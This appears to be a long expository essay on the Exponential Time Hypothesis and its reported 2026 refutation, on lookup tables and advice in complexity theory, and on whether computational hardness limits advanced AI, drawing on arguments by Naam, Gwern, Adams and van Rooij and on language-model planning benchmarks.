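Trying every assignment of a 3-SAT formula with *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618ⁿ steps. Later randomized algorithms reduced this to about 1.307ⁿ. The table gives the approximate input size that each running time allows, with some other rates for comparison.

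| Steps needed | Size within reach of 10¹² steps | Size within reach of 10¹⁸ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 40 | 60 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 57 | 86 |
| 1.307ⁿ | 103 | 155 |
| 1.001ⁿ | 27,600 | 41,500 |
| *n*³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| *n*¹⁰⁰ | 1 | 1 |

With a million times more computing power, exhaustive search can handle 20 more variables, and the 1.307ⁿ algorithm can handle about 52 more. An *n*¹⁰⁰ algorithm counts as polynomial, but it needs about 10³⁰ steps for an input of size 2. An exponential algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps is faster until *n* reaches about 1.4 million, where both take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps.

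The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe has performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. That is enough for exhaustive search on 398 variables, or for the 1.307ⁿ algorithm on about 1,030 variables. SAT solvers nevertheless handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas are far from the worst case.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

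All three running times for 3-SAT have the form 2^(*cn*), with *c* equal to 1, 0.69 and 0.39. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured a limit on how far *c* can fall. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that for some *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. A stronger version, SETH, is that the best possible *c* approaches 1 as the maximum clause length grows. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, since a 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^√*n* steps would refute ETH without being polynomial.

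OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. For clauses of any fixed maximum length, its algorithm decides whether a formula is satisfiable, and even counts the satisfying assignments. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps for some constant *C*. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks toward zero, so for every *c* > 0 the running time eventually drops below 2^(*cn*). SETH implies ETH, so it is false too.

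Anthropic released an algorithm with the same form of bound. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found its core on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies supplied machine-checked proofs in Lean. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler but somewhat slower versions, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Mazor and Pass's elementary proof takes 18 pages.

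### Pulling a formula apart

Counting a formula's solutions is much easier if the formula splits. If 100 variables fall into two halves that share no clause, a program can count the solutions of each half and multiply, which takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard formulas don't split, so the method in the main text of OpenAI's preprint builds a family of altered formulas, one for each value of a number *T*. The original formula is the one at *T* = 0, and at certain other values of *T* the altered formula almost splits.

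*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* illustrates this with the formula (*x*₁ or *x*₂) and (*x*₂ or *x*₃), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. True counts as 1 and false as 0, and each clause becomes a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The blend (1 − *T*) · *x*₂ + *T* · *x*₃ then replaces the shared variable *x*₂ in the second clause. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2*T*.

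- At *T* = 0 the total is 5, the number of solutions.
- At *T* = 1 the second clause has become "*x*₃ or *x*₃", so the clauses no longer share a variable. Three of the four settings of *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy the first clause and one of the two settings of *x*₃ satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
- The slope at *T* = 1 is −2. A straight line that has height 3 and slope −2 there has height 5 at *T* = 0.

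The algorithm thus recovers the count for the original formula from a value of *T* at which the formula splits into separate groups of variables. For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree, so the algorithm needs the polynomial's value, slope and higher derivatives at several values of *T*. It also can't remove every link between groups, so it lets a clause depend on variables outside its own group only through summaries, such as how many variables in another group are true, and goes through all combinations of the summaries' values.

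Small groups are quick to search but need more summaries, and using fewer values of *T* requires more derivatives. The preprint balances these trade-offs by using roughly √log *n* / (log log *n*)² groups. Searching a group takes time exponential in its size, so the saving depends on having many groups, but their number grows extremely slowly with *n*. With constant factors set to 1 and natural logarithms, the expression gives about half a group for 10¹⁰⁰ variables and stays above one group only from about 10²³⁹⁰ variables on.

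The interpolation method does not use structure that makes a formula easy. Ordinary methods take linear time to count the solutions of a chain of clauses that each link one variable to the next. *Limits and Constants* shows that, in a model of the interpolation method's running time, its basic form takes at least 2^((*n*/4)^(1/3)) steps on long chains. On random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, the same form takes at least 2^(*c*√*n*) steps for some constant *c*, so refining it could not give a polynomial-time algorithm. These limits don't cover the preprint's faster variants, one of which combines tables along a network.

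### Lower bounds that lost their premise

Researchers had derived hundreds of lower bounds from ETH and SETH, including the theorem that efficient inference requires bounded treewidth. The refutation affects them in different ways:

| Earlier claim | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the fewest guards for a museum with *n* corridor junctions takes 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | False |
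| Finding *k* mutual friends among *n* people takes about *n*^(*ck*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | Possibly true, but ETH no longer supports it |
| Deciding whether a tour can visit each of *n* towns once, on roads that never cross, takes 2^(*c*√*n*) steps for some *c* > 0 | ETH | A slightly weaker bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
| Finding two lists with no 1 in the same place, among *n* long lists of zeros and ones, takes nearly *n*² steps | SETH | Possibly true, but SETH no longer supports it |

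The museum problem can be solved in subexponential time because translating it into 3-SAT adds few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that this doesn't obviously work if the solution must be connected, as when guards must be able to pass messages along a chain. A natural translation then needs on the order of *n* log *n* variables, which makes the new bound no better than exhaustive search. Computational Complexity notes that the refutation also doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, which still take roughly 2ⁿ steps. Subexponential algorithms for every NP problem would need a far faster algorithm for 3-SAT.

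Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old bounds survive under the Satisfiability Hypothesis with a small loss in the exponent. For the tour, the hypothesis rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(*n*^0.49) steps. But the loss can be large in practice. Suppose a firm has *k* departments of *k* people each and wants a committee of one person from each department, all of whom get along. Trying every committee takes *k*ᵏ steps. ETH implied that no algorithm could be as fast as 2ᵏ, although the Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't exclude such an algorithm. With 20 departments, *k*ᵏ is about 10²⁶ and 2ᵏ is about a million. Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the lost bound for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

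### When the new algorithms start to help

The announced bound contains an unspecified constant *C*. *Limits and Constants* calculates that the bound beats exhaustive search only beyond about 10³² variables if *C* = 2, 10¹²⁶ if *C* = 3 and 10³⁵¹⁷ if *C* = 10. Even with *C* = 1, it beats the 1.307ⁿ algorithm only beyond about 10⁷⁹ variables, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

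Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the algorithm's settings to find where it stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the announced bound tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. One of its settings is roughly the number of binary digits in the input's size, divided by 131,072 and rounded down. The part of the algorithm that improves on exhaustive search starts only when this setting reaches 1.

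Other calculations put the useful range further out or compare the algorithms with stronger rivals:

| Algorithm | Threshold | Size | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | Stops being exhaustive search | 2^(10¹⁰) variables | Szeider |
| OpenAI, faster version | Proof guarantees a gain over exhaustive search, with few clauses per variable | Over 2^(10⁹) variables and clauses | *Limits and Constants* |
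| Anthropic, general 3-SAT | Beats the best earlier algorithms | 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables | Majdoddin |
| Anthropic, counting with one clause per variable | Beats the best earlier algorithms | 2^33858 clauses | Majdoddin |

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reduced the last two figures to about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) and 2⁴²⁰ by tightening the construction. Even 2⁴²⁰, about 10¹²⁶, far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

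The algorithm turns a formula into a network of tables in which every node is linked to every other, then merges nodes in groups. Each level of merging squares the number of nodes needed but divides the exponent of the running time by only about √2. To gain anything on general 3-SAT, the exponent has to fall to roughly a ten-thousandth of its value for exhaustive search, which takes about 27 levels. Starting from ten nodes and squaring 27 times gives a number with 134 million digits. Majdoddin proves that no choice of constants avoids the problem. By the same measure, no algorithm in a class that includes this one gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

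The refutation therefore removed the basis for a large body of theory, but it did not make any agent faster on any formula it could store. Even if ETH had been true, it would not have guaranteed that agents were slow, because *c* could have been as small as one millionth. The proven lower bound on circuits for the permanent is similarly weak at ordinary problem sizes.

A few lower bounds do apply to small inputs. In *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002), Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer studied a language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides every statement of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit in the observable universe. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, and it covers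 circuits designed in advance for exactly this length.

### Lookup tables

For most problems no such bound is known, and an agent may be able to save time by preparing. The simplest way to prepare is to solve every instance of a given size and store the answers. The Syzygy tablebases do this for chess endgames. They give the result of perfect play in any position with up to seven pieces, except the few in which castling is still possible, and a program can find the best move with a few lookups.

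| Pieces on the board, at most | Approximate size of the tables |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 gigabyte |
| 6 | 150 gigabytes |
| 7 | 18 terabytes |

Each additional chess piece multiplies the table's size by more than 100. A table for all 32 pieces would weigh about 200 trillion tons, even if it stored each of chess's roughly 10⁴³ positions on a single carbon atom.

Tables are even less practical for 3-SAT. Ten variables allow 960 clauses with three distinct variables each, and a formula can include or omit each clause, so the table would need 2⁹⁶⁰ entries, about 10²⁸⁹. Yet a program can solve any of these formulas by trying all 1,024 assignments. A table's size grows exponentially with the length of the question, which can be much greater than the number of unknowns.

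In an argument about minds, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length, and so converses like a person merely by looking up its answers. Aaronson discusses such machines in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Because the table exists as a mathematical object, a program for conversations of limited length is possible in principle. An argument that machines can't hold such conversations has to be about efficiency, for example that every such program would be too large or too slow.

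The same applies to perfect optimizers. If an agent can receive only finitely many histories of observations, a table could list an optimal action for each history, and an agent with that table would never have to calculate one. But if the histories are texts of 1,000 characters with 30 possible symbols, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ of them, so the table is impossible to build.

Work done in advance can save time even without a full table when many questions share a part. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a 2015 paper by David Adrian and colleagues, describes an attack on a key-exchange system whose security depends on a publicly known prime. After a week of calculation for one 512-bit prime, they needed only about a minute to break each connection that used it. The week's work was worthwhile because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime.

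### Advice

Complexity theorists model advance work as advice. The class P/poly contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve if it also receives an extra string, the advice, that depends only on the length of the input. The definition doesn't limit how long the advice takes to find, but the advice's length must grow only polynomially with the input's, which rules out a table of answers to every input.

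One useful kind of advice replaces random choices. Suppose a randomized program is usually right, and repetition has reduced its chance of error on any given input of *n* bits to less than 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so a random sequence of coin tosses fails on at least one of them with probability below 1/2. Some sequence therefore gives the right answer on every input, and that sequence can be the advice.

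With advice, a program can even solve problems that no program can solve alone. Suppose the input is a row of *n* ones, and the problem is to decide whether the *n*-th computer program ever halts. There is only one such input of each length, so a single bit of advice for each length is enough.

Short advice probably can't make NP-complete problems easy. In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if it could, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Questions with longer alternations of "some" and "every" would then be no harder than questions with two.

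Suppose that a fast program, given the right short advice, can tell whether any formula of a given length is satisfiable. It can then find a satisfying assignment by fixing the variables one at a time. A statement of the form "for every *y* there is some *z* that makes the formula true" is therefore equivalent to "there is some short advice with which, for every *y*, the program finds such a *z*". Bad advice can't make a false statement seem true, because the program checks each *z* it finds. This equivalence replaces "for every, some" with "some, for every", and applying it repeatedly reduces any longer alternation of quantifiers to two.

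Most experts doubt that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If it doesn't, polynomial-time agents can't solve every instance of an NP-complete problem, even with polynomially long advice that took centuries to prepare. By contrast, the theorem that excludes polynomial-time algorithms for *n* × *n* chess applies to a single program for boards of every size, and doesn't by itself exclude short advice for each size.

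Knowing the model in advance doesn't remove the difficulty either. An agent that always uses the same Bayesian network could try to convert it once into a form that answers every query quickly. Cooper's network for *n* variables can be extended to include every possible three-literal clause (9,120 clauses for 20 variables), each with a switch that turns it on or off. Setting the switches as evidence can select any 3-SAT formula on those variables, and one query then determines whether it is satisfiable, as in Cooper's reduction. A short converted form would therefore be advice for 3-SAT. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, such forms don't exist for all *n* unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

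### Training as advice

The weights of a trained AI model resemble advice in the complexity-theory sense. Developers do a large amount of computing once to produce this fixed string of numbers, which then helps with many different questions. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If those bits were a table of yes-or-no answers, they would cover only questions of up to about 43 bits, or five characters of text. The weights are useful for longer questions only if they capture patterns that many answers share.

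Training differs from advice in P/poly because it has to produce the weights by a feasible computation from available data, whereas advice can be anything, including the answers to halting problems. If a program could produce suitable advice for each input length in polynomial time, it could do so after seeing the question, and the problem would already be in P. Training can still save a great deal of time in practice, because developers do it once and many users benefit. The data can also contain the results of earlier work, such as solved problems, that the developers would not have had the resources to repeat.

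Karp and Lipton's theorem also assumes that the advice leads to the right answer on every input of a given length. Developers train a model to do well on the kinds of question in its training data, and accept errors on other kinds. The theorem does not settle how well a model of practical size can do on the kinds it was trained on.

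## Whether the results limit advanced AI

Intractability theorems alone don't show that AI can never become far more capable than people, though some writers argue this because both face the same intractable problems. The conclusion also requires premises about which problems matter and how valuable it is to solve more of them. Some of these premises can be tested on people and AI models.

### From hard problems to weak machines

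The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, sets out the argument step by step in order to attack it. It has roughly these premises:

1. Most valuable tasks contain hard problems, such as planning with hidden information.
2. An agent has to solve these problems in general and almost exactly.
3. The instances that matter are large.
4. With more computing power or skill, an agent can solve only slightly larger instances.
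5. Solving slightly larger instances brings slightly greater rewards, which never add up to much.

Gwern mainly criticizes the writer Ramez Naam, who applies the argument to AI that designs better AI. In Naam's example, the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers does twice as much work in the same time, so it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as they are. The new mind is then about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it, and Naam concludes that runaway growth will not happen.

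Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which produces a mind at 100% of its level with almost no design work. Naam's calculation also holds the available time and computing power fixed. Given four and a half times as long, the same AI could do nine times the work and design a mind three times as intelligent as the original team. With this scaling, each further increase in intelligence takes more work, but intelligence has no upper limit.

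### Hardness as a property of problems

Keith Adams, an engineer who helped start Facebook's AI research group, makes a more careful case in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). There are no theorems about what "intelligence" can do, because the word has no technical definition. Hardness is technically defined as a property of a problem, so it applies to every solver. If no efficient algorithm finds the shortest route through every list of cities, a superintelligent machine doesn't have one either. Adams infers that natural problems already constrain any AI, as they do people, and that engineers could use hard problems to build stronger constraints, as cryptographers do.

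This is a good answer to thought experiments that assume a machine has unlimited computing power. But a limit on all agents doesn't show how close any of them is to it. To show that a goal is out of an AI's reach, one would have to show that every way of achieving it requires solving a hard instance. Adams gives no example of such a goal outside cryptography, and admits to having no exact translation of cryptography into AI safety.

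Cryptography has also become a less reassuring example of a limit on AI. Adams wrote in April 2026 that serious people mostly don't expect strong AI to make cryptography obsolete. In December, AI companies disclosed discoveries that weaken some systems in use. An AI can't get around a hardness theorem, but it can discover that a problem is easier than people assumed.

### A theorem about learning to behave like a person

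Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behavior and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The data are pairs of a situation *s*, written as *n* bits, and something a person did in it. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviors, a smaller set *Bₛ* is human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, for which

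Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

If there are ten possible behaviors and two of them are human-like in each situation, a random choice is right 20% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat 20% by a margin ε that doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/*n*. Ingenia's method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof uses a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. A source produces bit strings, each labeled yes or no. The task is to determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. For example, the label might be the first bit of the string's encryption under a fixed secret key. A short program containing the key would then predict every label. If the labels were coin tosses instead, no such program could predict them, but the two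 sources would look the same to anyone without the key.

If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, one could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new samples. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a short predictor would exist. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem, and so every problem in NP, in randomized polynomial time. Most experts believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

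Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades, however impressive it looks, will be at best a "decoy" that differs from people in exponentially many situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof requires a learning method to work on every source of data a computer can sample efficiently, whereas human behavior is only one, highly structured source. The same proof would show that no method can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although neural networks do this well. It would also show that learning to tell light pictures from dark ones is intractable. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete.

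Repairing the proof would require defining human behavior mathematically and showing that it is hard to learn even for methods with suitable built-in assumptions, like those that help some neural networks with images. Another option is to look for a part of human behavior that can't be learned. For instance, people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and the results alone might not contain enough information to learn the algorithm. But the training data might also include the intermediate steps or a program for the same algorithm.

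Under Guerzhoy's objection, the theorem still holds as a result about learning in general, much like the hardness of parity with noise, but it implies nothing specific about people. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to show that learning human behavior is feasible. Even a repaired theorem would limit only how closely AI can resemble people, and AI doesn't need to resemble people to outperform them, since chess programs beat every grandmaster without playing like one.

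### Avoiding the hard version of a problem

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, rejects the argument's second premise because an agent facing an NP-hard problem can exploit some regularity in the instance, accept an approximate answer, or find a way to avoid the problem. The post goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, since ciphers work in practice only because some instances are hard. One commenter accepts that a superintelligence might never break certain ciphers.

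The reply is sound for many other tasks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* mentions a route-planning instance with 85,900 stops that researchers solved exactly. They also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. A haulage firm that drove a million kilometers a year on routes that good would waste at most 474 kilometers.

Protein folding was one of Naam's examples of an exponentially difficult problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. A chain of 100 amino acids that could each take three positions would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. In 1998, Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the shape with the lowest energy is NP-hard even in a simple model, where the chain consists of two kinds of bead on a cubic grid. Yet in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's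 neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes with about the accuracy of laboratory measurements, and its median score was 92.4 out of 100.

The theorem covers every possible chain, but living things mostly use chains that fold reliably and quickly. A chain whose best shape was very hard to find would often fail to reach that shape itself, so natural selection would tend to remove it. AlphaFold 2 also learned from over 100,000 known structures and compared each protein with its relatives in other species. It is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. Its success therefore depended on regularities in natural proteins and on decades of laboratory work, and other hard problems in chemistry may have fewer regularities and less earlier work to draw on.

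An agent can also change the problem. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse owners who put markings on the floor so that their robots always know their location. This turns planning with a hidden state into planning with a visible one, which can be much easier. Similarly, shops that set fixed prices no longer have to predict how each customer will haggle.

Gwern quotes a hope attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Von Neumann was talking about the weather, which people still can't control three-quarters of a century later. Control takes time, energy and access, and other people may resist it, as guards do when they vary their rounds so that burglars can't predict them.

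In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, one reader objects that nobody can compute how people will react to a plan. The replies suggest that an agent can often experiment and correct its mistakes instead of getting everything right the first time. However, an agent that gets only one attempt, as in a surprise attack, can't rely on experiments. Commenters also point out that engineers design processors and engines without trying every combination of parts. This shows that some enormous search spaces are manageable.

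### People and small knapsacks

The argument also assumes that people already do about as well as any physical agent could. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, tested people on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. The solver is given several items, each with a value and a weight, and must pick the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit.

Twenty people tried each of eight instances twice, with four minutes per attempt. A computer displayed the total value and weight of their current selection, and they earned more the closer they came to the best possible value. *Not so smart?*, a later study that used the same instances, reports that each instance had 10 or 12 items.

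| Measure | People | Random full knapsacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best selection found | 37.4% of attempts | 10%, with as many tries as people made |
| Value, as a share of the best possible | 97.4% | 85.3% |

People's success rate ranged from 2.7% on the hardest instance to 74.4% on the easiest, and it fell as measures of complexity from computer science rose. One of these measures is based on the greedy method, which adds items in order of value per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a camera that weighs 6 kg and is worth $66, and two lenses that weigh 5 kg and are worth $50 each. The greedy method takes the camera and has no room for a lens, but the two lenses are worth $100. It finds this selection if someone first puts in one lens, so the instance has a complexity of one. An instance that needs *k* items chosen correctly in advance has a complexity of *k*.

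Later work is consistent with this. *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation* reports that complexity affects people's effort and response times as well as their performance. *The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* describes an experiment in which 20 people in a brain scanner were given 56 graded instances and had 22 seconds on each to decide whether a selection with a given value existed. More effort doesn't necessarily help. *Not so smart?* found that "smart" drugs made people try harder but less effectively.

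These results support the idea that brains are subject to computational complexity, but they undermine the claim that people are close to the limit. Twelve items allow only 4,096 selections, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. NP-hardness doesn't matter for instances this small. People failed most of the time because their memory is small and they do arithmetic slowly. But they lost only 2.6% of the value on average, so a perfect optimizer would have earned little more on this task.

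### Language models on puzzles and plans

Tests of language models on problems of growing size have given conflicting results. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They took 25 samples from each model at each size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could reason at length before answering, was almost always right with five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at about eight (255 moves). On larger puzzles, accuracy fell to zero and the models reasoned less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help.

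Complexity theory doesn't predict a fundamental limit here, though Shojaee and colleagues saw signs of one. The Tower of Hanoi has a very long solution but a simple rule for each move, like the row of switches in the section on visible states. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which models had to write a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that some of the other puzzles in the original experiment had no solution.

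The original results also showed that the number of moves a puzzle requires is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. Claude made over 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed an 11-move river-crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data contained fewer examples of the river-crossing puzzle.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) describes a larger test, which compared language models with planning programs that had won international competitions. The test used 360 new tasks from eight domains, and some tasks involved stacking hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and separate software checked every plan. In a second round, random strings replaced all meaningful names, such as "drive" and "truck", so the models could not use them as hints.

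| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |

Any valid plan counted, however long. Corrêa and colleagues say planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. Gemini recognized some of the domains even without the names, so it may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data, but it also did well in domains it didn't recognize. The planning programs had 30 minutes on one processor core and often needed only seconds, while the models used far more computing power.

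Formal hardness doesn't explain where Gemini fell short. In Sokoban, which is PSPACE-complete, it solved 15 of 45 tasks, against 22 for Scorpion Maidu. But it also failed nine of 45 elevator tasks, where carrying passengers one at a time always gives a valid plan. Scorpion Maidu solved all 45. For stacking blocks, where finding some plan is also easy, *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grew only linearly with the complexity of the plan. The model listed which blocks had to move first and dealt with them in order, much as an ordinary algorithm would.

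Other tests from 2026 still find limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzle experiments to nine puzzles and newer models such as GPT-5 Pro. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles about rearranging items using a fixed set of moves. The models solved 17% to 42% of the puzzles without tools and 76% to 94% with them. A simple search program solves these puzzles in under a tenth of a second.

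Guo and colleagues explain the failures by errors that accumulate. In their model, the older GPT-4o makes an error in about 2% of its first steps, and this rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. The chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is then at most

exp(−0.02*m* − 0.001*m*(*m* + 1)/2)

The calculated accuracy is 77% for 10 steps and 34% for 30, close to GPT-4o's measured 78% and 34%. The researchers regard the growing error rate as a limit of the models' architecture. However, in Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools. If the error rate were a constant 2% per step, the probability of doing so would be only about 10⁻¹⁵. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but the error rate clearly depends on the model and the task.

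All these tests measure particular models, and companies have since released newer ones. The tests also show how much tools matter. An agent that can write and run a search program has the program's abilities as well as its own, so a test without tools is weak evidence of what the agent could do in the world. Tools don't remove worst-case hardness, though, because the search program is subject to it too.

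### More computing power and small advantages

The fourth premise is correct for exhaustive search, where a million times more computing power adds only 20 yes-or-no variables. Gwern suggests that faster hardware and better code could let an agent handle inputs two or ten times as large, but doubling from 40 variables to 80 in an exhaustive search takes about a trillion times as many steps. If the number of steps instead grows with the square of the input size, as in Naam's example, a million times more computing power is enough for inputs 1,000 times as large. Better algorithms can also bring larger gains than better hardware.

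Against the last premise, *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that small advantages can decide a contest. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

If there were no draws, Komodo would win 94% of single games against Carlsen and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Chess on an *n* × *n* board is EXPTIME-complete for both, and neither plays perfectly.

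Advantages in accuracy also compound in long plans. If a 50-step plan fails when any step fails, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 8% of the time, while one with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 61% of the time.

Not every advantage grows like this. In tic-tac-toe, a careful child can always draw against a superhuman opponent. In a chaotic system, small errors multiply until they spoil any forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A firm that plans its routes slightly better can reinvest its savings, but its rivals may copy the method.

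Gwern also compares human and cat brains. People have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet. So diminishing returns are compatible with enormous consequences, although language and knowledge accumulated over generations account for much of that impact.

AI systems can also be copied, an advantage that doesn't depend on solving hard problems. Training a person to play world-class Go takes many years, but anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program at once. Although a million copies searching together for a satisfying assignment can handle only 20 more variables than one copy, they can do a million times as much work when each answers letters or tests a different drug.

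### The best program for a given machine

If no agent can be a perfect optimizer, there must be some other standard for how good an agent could be. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A perfect optimizer always takes the best action. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

*p** = argmax V(*p*, *M*, *E*)

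The maximum is over all programs *p* that fit on the machine *M*, and V is the expected utility when *M* runs *p* in the environments *E*. V automatically accounts for the time the program spends computing, because the world keeps changing during that time.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels that arrive once a second. One program reads only the postcode, takes 0.4 seconds per parcel and is right 90% of the time. Another reads the whole address and is right 99% of the time, but takes 1.5 seconds, so it misses every third parcel and sorts only 66% of them correctly. The postcode program is better on this machine, but on one twice as fast, the full-address program is better because it takes 0.75 seconds and keeps up with the parcels.

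A physical agent can meet this standard. A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so one of them must be at least as good as all the others. The standard also avoids the difficulty Simon saw in accounting for the effort of searching. The agent doesn't have to calculate how long to think, because the choice of program already settles that. Russell and Subramanian constructed optimal programs for simple tasks with deadlines, such as sorting mail. For harder cases, they defined a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best one when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

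But somebody still has to find the bounded-optimal program, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of just 1,000 bits. Lusena and colleagues' results on hidden states imply that finding a program that earns a fixed fraction of the best reward is NP-hard, even for a machine with no memory, which can respond only to its latest observation. Hirahara's theorem is also relevant because it concerns the search for a short program that predicts well. So if P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds the bounded-optimal program for every machine and environment.

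*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, conjectures that finding highly intelligent programs takes time exponential in their length. Because evolution produced human intelligence, the post has to suppose that evolution was extremely lucky. Such luck would occur somewhere in a large enough universe, and observers would exist only where it did. Readers objected that an exponential problem may still be feasible at the size that matters, and that developers need only a good enough program, which is easier to find than the best one. Machine learning's record supports these objections. Training doesn't guarantee the best weights for a network of a given size, but it has found weights good enough to prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

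Bounded optimality does not imply any particular level of ability. The best program for an ordinary laptop may or may not be far better than a person at most tasks. The human brain is also unlikely to run the best program for its own hardware.

### Imperfect, superhuman and dangerous

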